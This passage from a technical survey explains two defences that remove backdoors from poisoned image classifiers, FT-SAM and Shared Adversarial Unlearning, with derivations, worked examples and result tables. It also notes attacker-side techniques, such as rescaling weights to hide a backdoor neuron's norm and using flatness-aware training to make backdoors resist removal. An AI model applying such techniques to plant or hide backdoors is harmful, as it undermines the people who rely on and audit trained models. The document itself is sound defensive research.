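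FT-SAM uses a variant of SAM that takes the size of each weight into account. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced this variant in *ASAM* to fix a flaw in the definition of sharpness. In a network built from neurons of the form $\max(0,\, w \cdot a + b)$, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs and loss unchanged. But it changes the sharpness, because a perturbation of fixed length is now smaller relative to the doubled weights and larger relative to the halved ones. Kwon and colleagues fixed this by measuring each perturbation relative to the weight it changes. Their version of sharpness was also a better predictor of how well networks would do on new data.

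Zhu and colleagues took over this constraint and applied it to the clean tuning set:

$$\min_{w} \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon), \qquad T_w = \mathrm{diag}(|w_1|, |w_2|, \dots, |w_d|)$$

$L$ is now the average classification loss on the clean tuning set, and $d$ is the number of weights. $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Multiplying $\epsilon$ by $T_w^{-1}$ divides each entry by the size of its weight, so for the same share of the budget, a weight of 2 can move four times as far as a weight of 0.5. This suited Zhu and colleagues, who wanted to perturb neurons with large weight norms the most because they had found that these neurons tend to have a high TAC.

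The inner step follows from a change of variable. Let $\tilde\epsilon = T_w^{-1}\epsilon$, so that $\epsilon = T_w\tilde\epsilon$ and the constraint becomes $\|\tilde\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho$. The straight-slope approximation is then

$$L(w + T_w\tilde\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \tilde\epsilon^{\top}\, T_w g$$

As in SAM, the best $\tilde\epsilon$ has length $\rho$ and points along the vector it is multiplied by, which here is $T_w g$:

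$$\tilde\epsilon = \rho\, \frac{T_w g}{\|T_w g\|_2} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \epsilon = T_w\tilde\epsilon = \rho\, \frac{T_w^2 g}{\|T_w g\|_2}$$

The outer step updates the weights with the gradient at the perturbed point, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w + \epsilon)$$

FT-SAM performs both steps once for each batch of clean images.

A network with just two weights shows the effect. Suppose the weights are $(2,\ 0.5)$, both gradients are 0.1 and $\rho = 1$. Then $T_w g = (0.2,\ 0.05)$, which has length 0.206, and $T_w^2 g = (0.4,\ 0.025)$. Dividing gives

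$$\epsilon \approx (1.94,\ 0.12)$$

The larger weight moves 16 times as far as the smaller one. Ordinary SAM with the same radius would move both by 0.71. FT-SAM then computes the gradient at about $(3.94,\ 0.62)$ and uses it to update the original weights, $(2,\ 0.5)$.

FT-SAM does not perturb a weight whose gradient is exactly zero. It therefore cannot directly perturb the weights of a neuron that never activates on clean images, and plain fine-tuning cannot directly update them either. But perturbing weights in earlier layers can activate the neuron, and its own weights then have a gradient at the perturbed point. In the ANP experiments, such perturbations caused backdoored networks to assign clean images to the target class. FT-SAM trains on the correct labels at perturbed points, so it probably penalises these errors directly.

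In their analysis, Zhu and colleagues sort neurons by TAC and compare their norms and gradients, but FT-SAM itself doesn't use TAC or rank neurons. It applies one formula to every weight, with no mask or pruning threshold. Iwahana and colleagues, who work on locating backdoor neurons, therefore list FT-SAM among the methods that don't identify them.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhu and colleagues tested FT-SAM on PreAct-ResNet18 with 5% clean data, 10% poisoning and $\rho = 2$. They used ten attack settings: the seven common attacks, the all-to-all variant of BadNets (which makes the model predict the class after the true one), the Trojan attack, and LF, which hides its trigger in smooth, low-frequency changes to the image. The table gives ASR in per cent, with mean clean accuracy in the last row. The "plain SAM" column shows FT-SAM without scaling by weight size.

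| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | ANP | I-BAU | Plain SAM | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.79 | 1.70 | 3.83 | 4.48 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 74.42 | 1.16 | 2.56 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| Blended | 97.71 | 82.22 | 57.38 | 6.00 | 2.44 | 4.91 |
| Input-Aware | 98.35 | 65.85 | 11.10 | 8.92 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| LC | 99.93 | 10.76 | 0.18 | 18.99 | 6.19 | 3.52 |
| LF | 99.06 | 93.89 | 26.38 | 11.99 | 6.73 | 3.81 |
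| SIG | 97.87 | 5.74 | 97.24 | 1.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| SSBA | 97.07 | 90.04 | 16.18 | 2.89 | 5.78 | 2.80 |
| Trojan | 99.99 | 35.50 | 84.82 | 0.54 | 14.02 | 4.12 |
| WaNet | 98.90 | 1.26 | 1.54 | 0.88 | 1.89 | 0.96 |
| **Mean ASR** | 95.71 | 38.81 | 30.12 | 5.73 | 4.19 | 2.47 |
| **Mean ACC** | 91.24 | 91.83 | 90.80 | 88.19 | 91.01 | 92.10 |

FT-SAM's main strength is consistency. Its highest ASR across the attacks is 4.91%, while ANP and plain fine-tuning each leave at least one backdoor almost intact. I-BAU has the closest mean ASR but loses three points of clean accuracy. FT-SAM's mean DER is 96.62%, and the maximum possible for these attacks is about 97.9%.

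FT-SAM raises mean clean accuracy above that of the backdoored models, but this mean makes the method look slightly better than it is. The increase comes from SIG and LC, whose damaged models each regain more than six points. Across the other eight settings, FT-SAM lowers clean accuracy by about half a point on average.

ANP does much worse here than in the tests by Wu and Wang, who reported an average ASR of just over 1% on a partly overlapping set of attacks. Zhu and colleagues raised ANP's pruning threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 because the recommended value failed to remove backdoors, and they suggest that the best threshold varies by attack. FT-SAM's scores in later papers also differ a good deal from those reported here.

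They did not measure robust accuracy, so their results don't show how often the purified model classifies triggered images correctly. The plotted features are encouraging, since the triggered images now lie among the clean ones instead of clustering together.

### How far weight size explains the result

Zhu and colleagues attribute FT-SAM's success to its effect on neurons with large weights. In their plots for ten attacks, neurons with larger weight norms also tend to have higher TAC. FT-SAM reduces the norms overall and changes the largest ones most, while plain fine-tuning barely changes the norms. They argue that the network's output then depends more evenly on its neurons, so a few strong backdoor features can no longer determine it.

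The results for plain SAM suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. Without scaling by weight size, SAM already cuts mean ASR from the 38.81% of fine-tuning to 4.19%, about 95% of the total improvement. Scaling helps most against the Trojan attack and adds about a point of clean accuracy, but plain SAM does slightly better against Blended and SIG. The two versions used different radii, 2 with scaling and 0.5 without, because a larger unscaled perturbation would have damaged clean accuracy. This makes the comparison a little rough, but hardly enough to reverse the conclusion.

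The theorem by Kwon and colleagues raises another difficulty. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged and halves the gradients on the incoming weights. FT-SAM's formula then perturbs those weights by twice as much, which is the same proportion of their size as before. This is because the proportional perturbation of a weight depends on its size multiplied by its gradient, and that product stays the same. The two-weight example doesn't show this because its gradients are equal. An attacker could shrink a backdoor neuron's norm in this way without altering the backdoor, so a backdoor doesn't need a large norm, even though training tends to produce one.

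A more direct test is to shrink the weights without perturbing them. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned against six of the attacks with an added penalty $\gamma\|w\|_2^2$, which pulls every weight towards zero. With $\gamma = 0.01$, ASR averages about 6.5% and clean accuracy 89.9%. On the same six attacks, plain fine-tuning leaves an average ASR of about 61.5%, and FT-SAM reaches 3.1% with 92.4% accuracy.

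Smaller weights therefore weaken backdoors, and the penalty gets close for such a simple method. But $\gamma$ is hard to set. The Blended, LF and SSBA backdoors all keep an ASR above 67% with $\gamma = 0.001$, while clean accuracy falls to between 28% and 49% with $\gamma = 0.05$.

The strongest evidence against a simple link between SAM and weight size comes from *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), by a team that shares members with the first. They trained networks with SAM on data that still contained the poisoned images, and the backdoor got stronger. Neurons with a high TAC ended up with larger norms and a still higher TAC than after ordinary training, while TAC could fall in neurons unrelated to the backdoor.

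Zhang and colleagues use this to find poisoned images, which stand out more in such a network. With SAM alone, one detector caught 90.6% of Blended images, up from 32.9%. The researchers note that their result is the opposite of FT-SAM's and attribute the difference to the training data. SAM strengthens whatever features help on the data it trains on, and evidently has no built-in tendency to shrink backdoor neurons. Responding to the trigger does not help on a clean tuning set, so FT-SAM depends on the purity of that set as much as on the perturbation.

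### Other datasets, less clean data and the choice of radius

FT-SAM also outperforms plain fine-tuning on other datasets and on VGG19-BN, an older and simpler architecture. The figures are clean accuracy / ASR in per cent, averaged over eight to ten attacks at 10% poisoning.

| Dataset | Network | Radius $\rho$ | No defence | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 2 | 91.24 / 95.71 | 91.83 / 38.81 | 92.10 / 2.47 |
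| CIFAR-10 | VGG19-BN | 6 | 87.90 / 87.42 | 89.60 / 16.35 | 89.22 / 2.83 |
| GTSRB | PreAct-ResNet18 | 8 | 97.35 / 97.71 | 98.09 / 62.43 | 97.02 / 0.57 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PreAct-ResNet18 | 8 | 56.35 / 89.64 | 55.75 / 41.76 | 52.18 / 1.16 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG19-BN | 6 | 50.98 / 81.65 | 51.64 / 52.19 | 50.68 / 1.49 |

Tiny ImageNet is the hardest of these datasets for the rival methods. With PreAct-ResNet18, I-BAU leaves a mean ASR of 60.54%. Zhu and colleagues think this may be because the images are larger, and searching over more pixels is harder. ANP reaches 14.05% but loses 14 points of clean accuracy. FT-SAM loses about four points, which Zhu and colleagues call slight, though it is a significant loss for a model that starts at 56%.

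FT-SAM needs little clean data. With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images, its mean ASR over the ten settings is 2.2%, no worse than with ten times as many images, and its mean clean accuracy is 90.4%. Extra clean images mainly help preserve accuracy. Plain fine-tuning's mean ASR falls from about 48% with 1% clean data to 39% with 5% and 33% with 10%, still far above FT-SAM's. The gain varies between attacks. With 10% clean data instead of 1%, ASR drops from 69.51% to 10.44% for Input-Aware but only from 98.87% to 69.22% for LF, and it stays above 99% for the Trojan attack.

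FT-SAM also remained effective at lower poisoning rates in these experiments. Mean ASR on CIFAR-10 was 3.91% when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data and 3.21% at 1%. However, tests later in 2023 found FT-SAM much weaker at low rates.

The radius $\rho$ is the most important setting. A larger $\rho$ removes more of the backdoor but risks a larger drop in clean accuracy, especially when the tuning set is small. Zhu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 8 against four difficult attacks and describe the method as not very sensitive to $\rho$, though small values sometimes left a backdoor partly working. They still chose different values, from 2 to 8, depending on the dataset and the network. A defender has to choose $\rho$ using clean accuracy alone, as with the stopping point in Fine-Pruning.

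FT-SAM can also replace the fine-tuning step in other defences. After ANP pruning, FT-SAM cuts the ASR of Blended from 57.38% to 2.57% and that of LF from 26.38% to 4.00%. It works less well with Fine-Pruning, where pruning the least active neurons and then running FT-SAM leaves the ASR at 33.76% for LC, 17.42% for LF and 14.73% for SSBA. FT-SAM alone leaves all three below 4%, so in these cases a defender would do better not to prune.

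### What the second gradient costs

FT-SAM computes two gradients for each update, one to find the perturbation and one at the perturbed point, so an epoch takes about twice as long as in plain fine-tuning. Total computation is still modest because the tuning set is small. On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs over 2,500 images with two gradients each come to 500,000 image gradients, as many as in ten ordinary epochs over the full training set. For comparison, Foret and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs or more.

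When Foret and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary training, they gave the ordinary runs twice as many epochs to make up for SAM's extra computation. Zhu and colleagues gave FT-SAM and plain fine-tuning 100 epochs each, so FT-SAM had twice the computing time. Another 100 epochs of plain fine-tuning would probably have changed little, because the gradients were so small.

### Later tests of the link between sharpness and backdoors

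Recent work gives limited support to the idea, which FT-SAM's success might suggest, that backdoored networks can be recognised because they sit in unusually sharp regions of the loss landscape. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that an auditor could use to check a model's quality. They found that ordinary sharpness, measured once around the finished model, can fail to flag a backdoored network. The loss may be sharp for only part of the data and look flat on average, or the network may sit in a small flat region next to much steeper ones.

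Their alternative, directional sharpness, applies a short series of SAM-style perturbations, each computed on a small random batch, and measures the loss's sharpness after each one. These perturbations soon push a network out of a narrow flat region but not out of a broad one. In their experiments, this flagged backdoored models that both test accuracy and ordinary sharpness had missed. FT-SAM similarly computes a new perturbation for every batch during training, which may help to explain why it works even on networks that appear flat in a single measurement. However, directional sharpness uses the training data, which a defender with only a downloaded model does not have.

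Attackers can also use SAM. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) used it while planting a backdoor, which left the network in a flat region of the loss surface where fine-tuning defences, including FT-SAM, have difficulty removing the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that match images with text, where the more persistent of two backdoors had a loss surface with about half the peak curvature of the other's.

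Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, doubt that poisoning changes the weights' loss surface much. They trained logistic regression, a single-layer classifier, on handwritten digits with and without a patch trigger. Poisoning raised the curvature of the loss only marginally with respect to the weights, but much more with respect to the input pixels.

Their explanation is easiest to follow in linear regression, where the loss's curvature with respect to the weights depends only on the input images, not their labels. A small patch on a small share of the images hardly changes the set as a whole, so it hardly changes this curvature. But the model must respond strongly to the patch, because a few pixels have to flip its answer, so the loss is steep or sharply curved with respect to those pixels.

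Granziol and Flynn acknowledge that their theory does not extend to deep networks, and they studied only triggers that add the same signal to every image, which excludes attacks such as WaNet. They also cite earlier papers that disagree about whether backdoors increase curvature in the weights. None of this contradicts FT-SAM's results, because the method requires only a perturbation that disturbs the clean predictions, whether or not the backdoor increased the curvature. But if a backdoor shows more clearly in the network's response to input changes than to weight changes, that is a good reason to perturb the images, as I-BAU does.

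## Mid-2023: unlearning shared adversarial examples (SAU)

Wei and colleagues introduced Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) in 2023. Like I-BAU, it searches for harmful changes to the clean images and trains the network to resist them, but it computes a separate change for each image and uses an untouched copy of the backdoored model to identify which changes matter for the backdoor.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

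An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network misclassify it. Ordinary networks are vulnerable to many such examples, with or without a backdoor. A program can find them by keeping the weights fixed and using gradients to change the pixels in ways that raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it.

The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, moving every pixel value up or down by the same amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several steps:

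$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y))\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\eta$ the step size and $S$ the set of allowed perturbations. If a step takes $\delta$ outside $S$, the projection $\Pi_S$ brings it back to the nearest allowed perturbation. A common choice of $S$ limits the change in any single pixel value, and the projection then reduces any larger change to that limit.

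Adversarial training teaches a network to classify such images correctly:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta_i \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training makes networks more robust but usually lowers their accuracy on clean images, because they also have to fit many distorted ones.

Adversarial training is a natural defence to try against backdoors because a trigger, like an adversarial perturbation, is a change to the input that produces a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data can make a network more vulnerable to the backdoor. If the defender instead applies it later, while fine-tuning on clean data, the network has no triggered examples to learn from.

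### Why adversarial risk is too loose a bound

The defender would like to minimise the backdoor risk $R_{\text{bd}}$, which is the attack success rate (ASR) on the images in the clean tuning set that do not belong to the target class. The defender can't compute this risk without the trigger, so Wei and colleagues look for a computable upper bound on it.

One candidate is the adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}$, the share of the same images that the network misclassifies under at least one perturbation in $S$. Suppose that the trigger is itself an allowed perturbation, so that $g(x) - x$ lies in $S$ for every image. Whenever the trigger works, some allowed perturbation has then fooled the network, and therefore

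$$R_{\text{bd}} \le R_{\text{adv}}$$

Most adversarial examples have nothing to do with the backdoor. Wei and colleagues ran adversarial training on a Tiny ImageNet model with the Blended backdoor and found a large gap between the two risks. ASR went up and down during training, and clean accuracy dropped substantially.

To narrow the gap, they compare the answers of two networks, the original backdoored model and the copy under repair. Take a picture of a cat with a perturbation that makes the model under repair answer "aeroplane". There are three possibilities:

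| Type | Backdoored model | Model under repair |
|---|---|---|
| I, shared | aeroplane | aeroplane |
| II | cat | aeroplane |
| III | dog | aeroplane |

A shared adversarial example is one that both networks assign to the same wrong class. "Shared" refers to the two networks, not to a perturbation common to several images or features common to several classes.

Suppose the backdoored model assigns the triggered image $g(x)$ to the target class. If the attack still succeeds on the model under repair, that model also assigns $g(x)$ to the target class. Both models then give the same wrong answer, so $g(x)$ is by definition a shared adversarial example.

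Wei and colleagues use this to drop the irrelevant examples from the bound. Let $h_b$ be the backdoored model and $h$ the model under repair. Let $D_{-t}$ be the tuning images outside the target class, and $D_s$ those among them on which the trigger fools the backdoored model. The new quantity is

$$R_{\text{sub}} = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|} \sum_{x \in D_{-t}} \max_{\delta \in S} \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta) = h_b(x+\delta) \neq y] & \text{if } x \in D_s \\ \mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta) \neq y] & \text{if } x \notin D_s \end{cases}$$

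The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For images on which the trigger originally worked, only shared examples count. For the rest, every adversarial example counts, because the repair might accidentally make the trigger work on them. The result lies between the other two risks:

$$R_{\text{bd}} \le R_{\text{sub}} \le R_{\text{adv}}$$

The defender can't compute $R_{\text{sub}}$ either, since $D_s$ depends on the trigger and $D_{-t}$ on the target class. SAU therefore works with $R_{\text{share}}$, the share of all $N$ tuning images that have a shared adversarial example. This is no longer a strict upper bound on the backdoor risk, but it comes close. If the trigger originally succeeded on a share $a$ of the images in $D_{-t}$, then

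$$R_{\text{bd}} \le \frac{N}{|D_{-t}|} R_{\text{share}} + (1 - a)$$

For a CIFAR-10 model with ten equal classes and a starting ASR of 97%, the right-hand side is $1.11\, R_{\text{share}} + 0.03$. The approximation introduces little error when the backdoor is strong.

Wei and colleagues use the same reasoning to derive three similar bounds. The first is for a single perturbation added to every image, as in I-BAU, but it holds only for triggers that add a fixed pattern. The second is for a defender who knows the target class, and is tighter still. The third is for backdoors with several triggers or targets.

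### The search and the update

SAU replaces these yes-or-no conditions with losses that have useful gradients. Let $p(x;\theta)$ be the list of class probabilities from the model under repair, and $p(x;\theta_b)$ the list from the backdoored model. For each image, the inner search looks for

$$\delta_i^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\; \lambda_3 L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{share}}$$

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{CE}(p(x_i+\delta;\theta), y_i) + \text{CE}(p(x_i+\delta;\theta_b), y_i)\big]$$

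$$L_{\text{share}} = -\text{JS}\big(p(x_i+\delta;\theta),\, p(x_i+\delta;\theta_b)\big)$$

CE is the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so raising $L_{\text{adv}}$ pushes both networks away from the correct answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Because of the minus sign in $L_{\text{share}}$, raising it brings the two networks closer to agreement.

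With the perturbations fixed, the outer step updates the weights of the model under repair to reduce

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\lambda_1\, \text{CE}(p(x_i;\theta), y_i) + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{sar}}(x_i + \delta_i^*)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{sar}}(\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} -\log\big(1 - p_{\tilde{y}}(\tilde{x};\theta)\big) & \text{if } \tilde{y} \neq y \\ 0 & \text{if } \tilde{y} = y \end{cases}, \qquad \tilde{y} = h_b(\tilde{x})$$

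The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second lowers the probability of whichever wrong class the backdoored model predicts for the perturbed image, and is zero if that model classifies the image correctly.

The procedure for each batch of clean images is as follows:

1. The program sets up a new perturbation for each image.
2. It takes five PGD steps on the inner objective, with both networks' weights fixed.
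3. It updates the weights of the model under repair once, using the outer loss.
4. It moves to the next batch. The backdoored copy never changes.

Wei and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = \lambda_4 = 1$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.01$. They let each pixel value change by at most 0.2, a fifth of the range if values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. The step size is also 0.2, so a search that starts from zero can reach the limit in its first step. They train for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 20 on Tiny ImageNet.

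The two networks are identical at the start, so every adversarial example is shared and $L_{\text{share}}$ is zero for any perturbation. Only $L_{\text{adv}}$ guides the search then, and its small weight doesn't matter because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. As the networks diverge, $L_{\text{share}}$ steers the search towards errors that the model being repaired still shares with the backdoored one.

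### One image through a full round

Imagine a network with only three classes, partway through repair, and a clean picture of a cat. The target class is aeroplane, though the defender doesn't know this. After five PGD steps, the networks assign these probabilities to the perturbed picture:

| | Cat | Aeroplane | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Model under repair | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

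Both models predict "aeroplane", so this is a shared adversarial example. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.20 + 3.00) = 2.10$ and the divergence is 0.069, so the inner objective is $0.01 \times 2.10 - 0.069 \approx -0.048$.

In the outer step, the backdoored model's wrong answer is aeroplane, so $L_{\text{sar}} = -\log(1 - 0.60) = 0.92$. If the model under repair gives the clean picture a 0.95 probability of being a cat, the clean loss is $-\log 0.95 = 0.05$ and the total is 0.97. Almost all of the loss that the outer step minimises therefore comes from the perturbed picture.

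If later updates bring the aeroplane probability down to 0.20, $L_{\text{sar}}$ falls to 0.22, whether the remaining 0.80 goes to cat or to dog. But the gradient pushes up the score of every other class in proportion to its current probability, so here the push is three times as strong for cat as for dog. SAU will therefore probably restore the correct class if it is already the runner-up, but may well replace one wrong answer with another if a different class is.

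### What each half contributes

Wei and colleagues replaced each half of SAU with the corresponding half of ordinary adversarial training and ran each version five times on Tiny ImageNet. The figures are clean accuracy / ASR in per cent.

| Search | Weight update | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | SAU | 50.60 / 0.27 | 51.47 / 0.02 | 51.31 / 0.72 |
| SAU | ordinary | 37.21 / 0.30 | 38.35 / 1.77 | 36.68 / 0.17 |
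| ordinary | SAU | 53.05 / 28.57 | 53.16 / 69.22 | 52.57 / 68.65 |
| ordinary | ordinary | 46.66 / 2.48 | 46.39 / 38.03 | 46.69 / 13.68 |

The search for shared examples removes the backdoor, and the outer loss keeps clean accuracy about 13 to 15 points higher than the ordinary update does. The ordinary update requires the correct label for every perturbed image, which is much harder to learn than avoiding one particular wrong label. SAU requires only that the model avoid the wrong label, and this looser requirement is also its main weakness.

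SAU doesn't make the network robust to adversarial examples in general. In a ten-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the shared adversarial risk fell along with ASR, but the ordinary adversarial risk stayed high. Wei and colleagues attribute this to their limit on pixel changes, which is far larger than is usual in work on adversarial robustness.

### Results by dataset and network

The table gives clean accuracy / ASR / robust accuracy (R-ACC) in per cent. CIFAR-10 figures are averages over seven attacks and GTSRB figures over six. The VGG19 here has no batch normalisation, unlike the VGG19-BN in the FT-SAM tests.

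| Dataset | Network | Poisoning rate | No defence | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 91.04 / 96.91 / 2.94 | 90.41 / 2.51 / 79.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 5% | 92.84 / 93.44 / 6.16 | 91.13 / 2.51 / 78.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 10% | 86.54 / 94.88 / 4.68 | 84.96 / 3.92 / 49.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 5% | 89.90 / 75.99 / 21.73 | 87.83 / 13.60 / 52.03 |
| GTSRB | VGG19 | 10% | 95.84 / 87.31 / 6.01 | 96.04 / 2.53 / 39.85 |

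On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 at 10% poisoning, the highest ASR remaining after SAU is 6.14%, for Blended. The advantage over I-BAU is largest for Input-Aware, which gives every image its own trigger. Its ASR is 1.27% after SAU and 63.36% after I-BAU. This fits the idea that perturbing each image separately helps against triggers that differ between images, but it is only one run, and at 5% poisoning I-BAU reduced the same attack's ASR to 7.63%.

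Separate perturbations may also be preferable in practice, since Zeng and colleagues had already found the usual way of building a single perturbation unstable. That method adds together changes computed for different images, and these can cancel out.

SAU also works against backdoors with several targets at once. In all-to-all versions of BadNets, Blended, Input-Aware, LF and SIG, it reduced ASR to between 1.0% and 2.2%, with R-ACC between 82% and 91%. It remained effective with up to half of the training data poisoned. The highest ASR in those tests was 11.58%, for Blended at 30% poisoning.

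SAU needs more clean data than FT-SAM to preserve accuracy. With 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% on the three attacks tested. With 500, accuracy fell to 83.04% on the BadNets model but stayed near 88% on the other two. With 50, ASR was still at most 11.62%, but accuracy was only 67% to 74%.

SAU's weak results come mostly from VGG19 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19 and 5% poisoning, it left SIG with an ASR of 73.47%, which accounts for most of the high average. On Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18 and 10% poisoning, it removed BadNets, Blended, Input-Aware and LF but failed on WaNet. Clean accuracy fell by about three to six points where the removal succeeded. LF was harder to remove at the lower poisoning rate of 5%, where it kept an ASR of 44.27%.

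Wei and colleagues report clean accuracy only as an overall figure. Song and colleagues, who measured accuracy for each class, didn't test SAU, but their results for I-BAU are a reason for some caution about similar methods. On a GTSRB model with the Input-Aware backdoor, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points but lowered accuracy on one class by 25 points.

### Low attack success, wrong answers

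Some of SAU's lowest ASRs come with a very low R-ACC:

| Dataset and network | Poisoning rate | Attack | ACC after | ASR after | R-ACC before | R-ACC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | BadNets | 51.52 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 51.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 10% | BadNets | 38.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 14.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 5% | BadNets | 39.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 6.27 |
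| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 5% | Blended | 39.47 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 5.14 |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | LF | 96.08 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 16.89 |
| GTSRB, VGG19 | 10% | Input-Aware | 96.48 | 0.01 | 22.35 | 11.34 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 5% | Input-Aware | 87.79 | 0.10 | 25.77 | 13.71 |

SAU lowers the ASR of BadNets from 99.98% to 0.00% on Tiny ImageNet with VGG19 and 5% poisoning, for a defence effectiveness rating (DER) of 97.26%. But the purified model classifies only 6.27% of triggered images correctly, compared with 39.95% of clean ones. As with Fine-Pruning on WaNet, the trigger still causes errors, though the model hardly ever predicts the attacker's target class.

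SAU lowered R-ACC for the two Input-Aware models in the table. The repaired models no longer assign triggered images to the target class, but they misclassify many triggered images that the backdoored models had classified correctly.

The objective allows this because a perturbed image stops being shared once the two networks classify it differently. The model under repair can do this by predicting either the correct class or a different wrong one. The bound has the same limitation, since it concerns only how often the trigger produces the target class. SAU's clean-image term does not act directly on triggered images.

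The trigger hiding what is in the picture could partly explain the results for Blended, whose overlay is clearly visible at the strength used here. It can't explain the GTSRB results, because those images still contained the information needed for the correct answer. Neural Cleanse, an older defence that reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it, reached an R-ACC of 77.37% on the same LF model and 94.22% on the same Input-Aware model with VGG19.

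SAU's results depend heavily on the network. After SAU, PreAct-ResNet18 classified Tiny ImageNet images carrying the BadNets trigger almost as accurately as clean images. Wei and colleagues don't explain why results differ between networks.

In *Don't Shift the Trigger*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in text classifiers repaired by gradient ascent, which means raising the loss on triggered examples labelled with the target class. The trigger kept its influence but now pushed texts into different classes, which they call trigger shifting. To counter this, they add a penalty that limits how strongly the repair pushes away from the target class. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) explains that the shift happens because making the target class less likely automatically makes the others relatively more likely. SAU doesn't use known triggered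 examples, but $L_{\text{sar}}$ pushes away from a wrong class in much the same way.

### Is the trigger really a small perturbation?

SAU's theory assumes that the trigger is an allowed perturbation. Wei and colleagues call this assumption mild, since attackers want their triggers to be inconspicuous. With a limit of 0.2 per pixel value, it holds for only some of the attacks they tested.

Blended stays within the limit of 0.2 per pixel value. The triggered image is $0.2k + 0.8x$, so each pixel value changes by $0.2(k - x)$, which can't exceed 0.2 when values run from 0 to 1. BadNets usually exceeds the limit, because a white patch changes any pixel value below 0.8 by more than 0.2, and a dark pixel by nearly 1.

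Yet SAU does better against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 1.53%, than against Blended, with 6.14%, so the assumption evidently doesn't need to hold for SAU to work. A search that cannot reproduce the whole patch may still find weaker patterns that activate some of the same weights. But BadNets is an easy case, because plain fine-tuning often removes it too.

WaNet is a better test because it moves pixels, and near a sharp edge even a slight shift can change a pixel's value a lot. Wei and colleagues found that the largest change per image averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. SAU removed WaNet from the CIFAR-10 model, leaving an ASR of 1.02%, but not from the Tiny ImageNet model. They conclude that the Tiny ImageNet trigger lay outside the range of the search, and that defences based on adversarial training will generally work poorly against large triggers.

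Another of their experiments, which reran SAU on CIFAR-10 with a limit of only 0.1, makes this explanation less certain. The average WaNet trigger was then about 1.7 times the limit, almost exactly the same ratio as in the failed Tiny ImageNet run, but ASR still fell to 3.12%. Trigger size may well contribute to the failure, but the Tiny ImageNet run also had 20 times as many classes, larger images and a shorter repair.

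For future work, Wei and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of perturbation in one search. Just raising the limit would satisfy the assumption more often, but would also allow many more adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor.

### A later retest and a different search

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind FT-SAM, retested SAU on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Over eight attacks, SAU left a mean ASR of 9.96% and reduced mean clean accuracy from 89.91% to 83.82%, a much larger loss than in the original tests. It was least effective against SIG, where the ASR was 35.22%. SAU still had a lower mean ASR than the other earlier defences in the comparison, including ANP at 15.30% and I-BAU at 33.77%.

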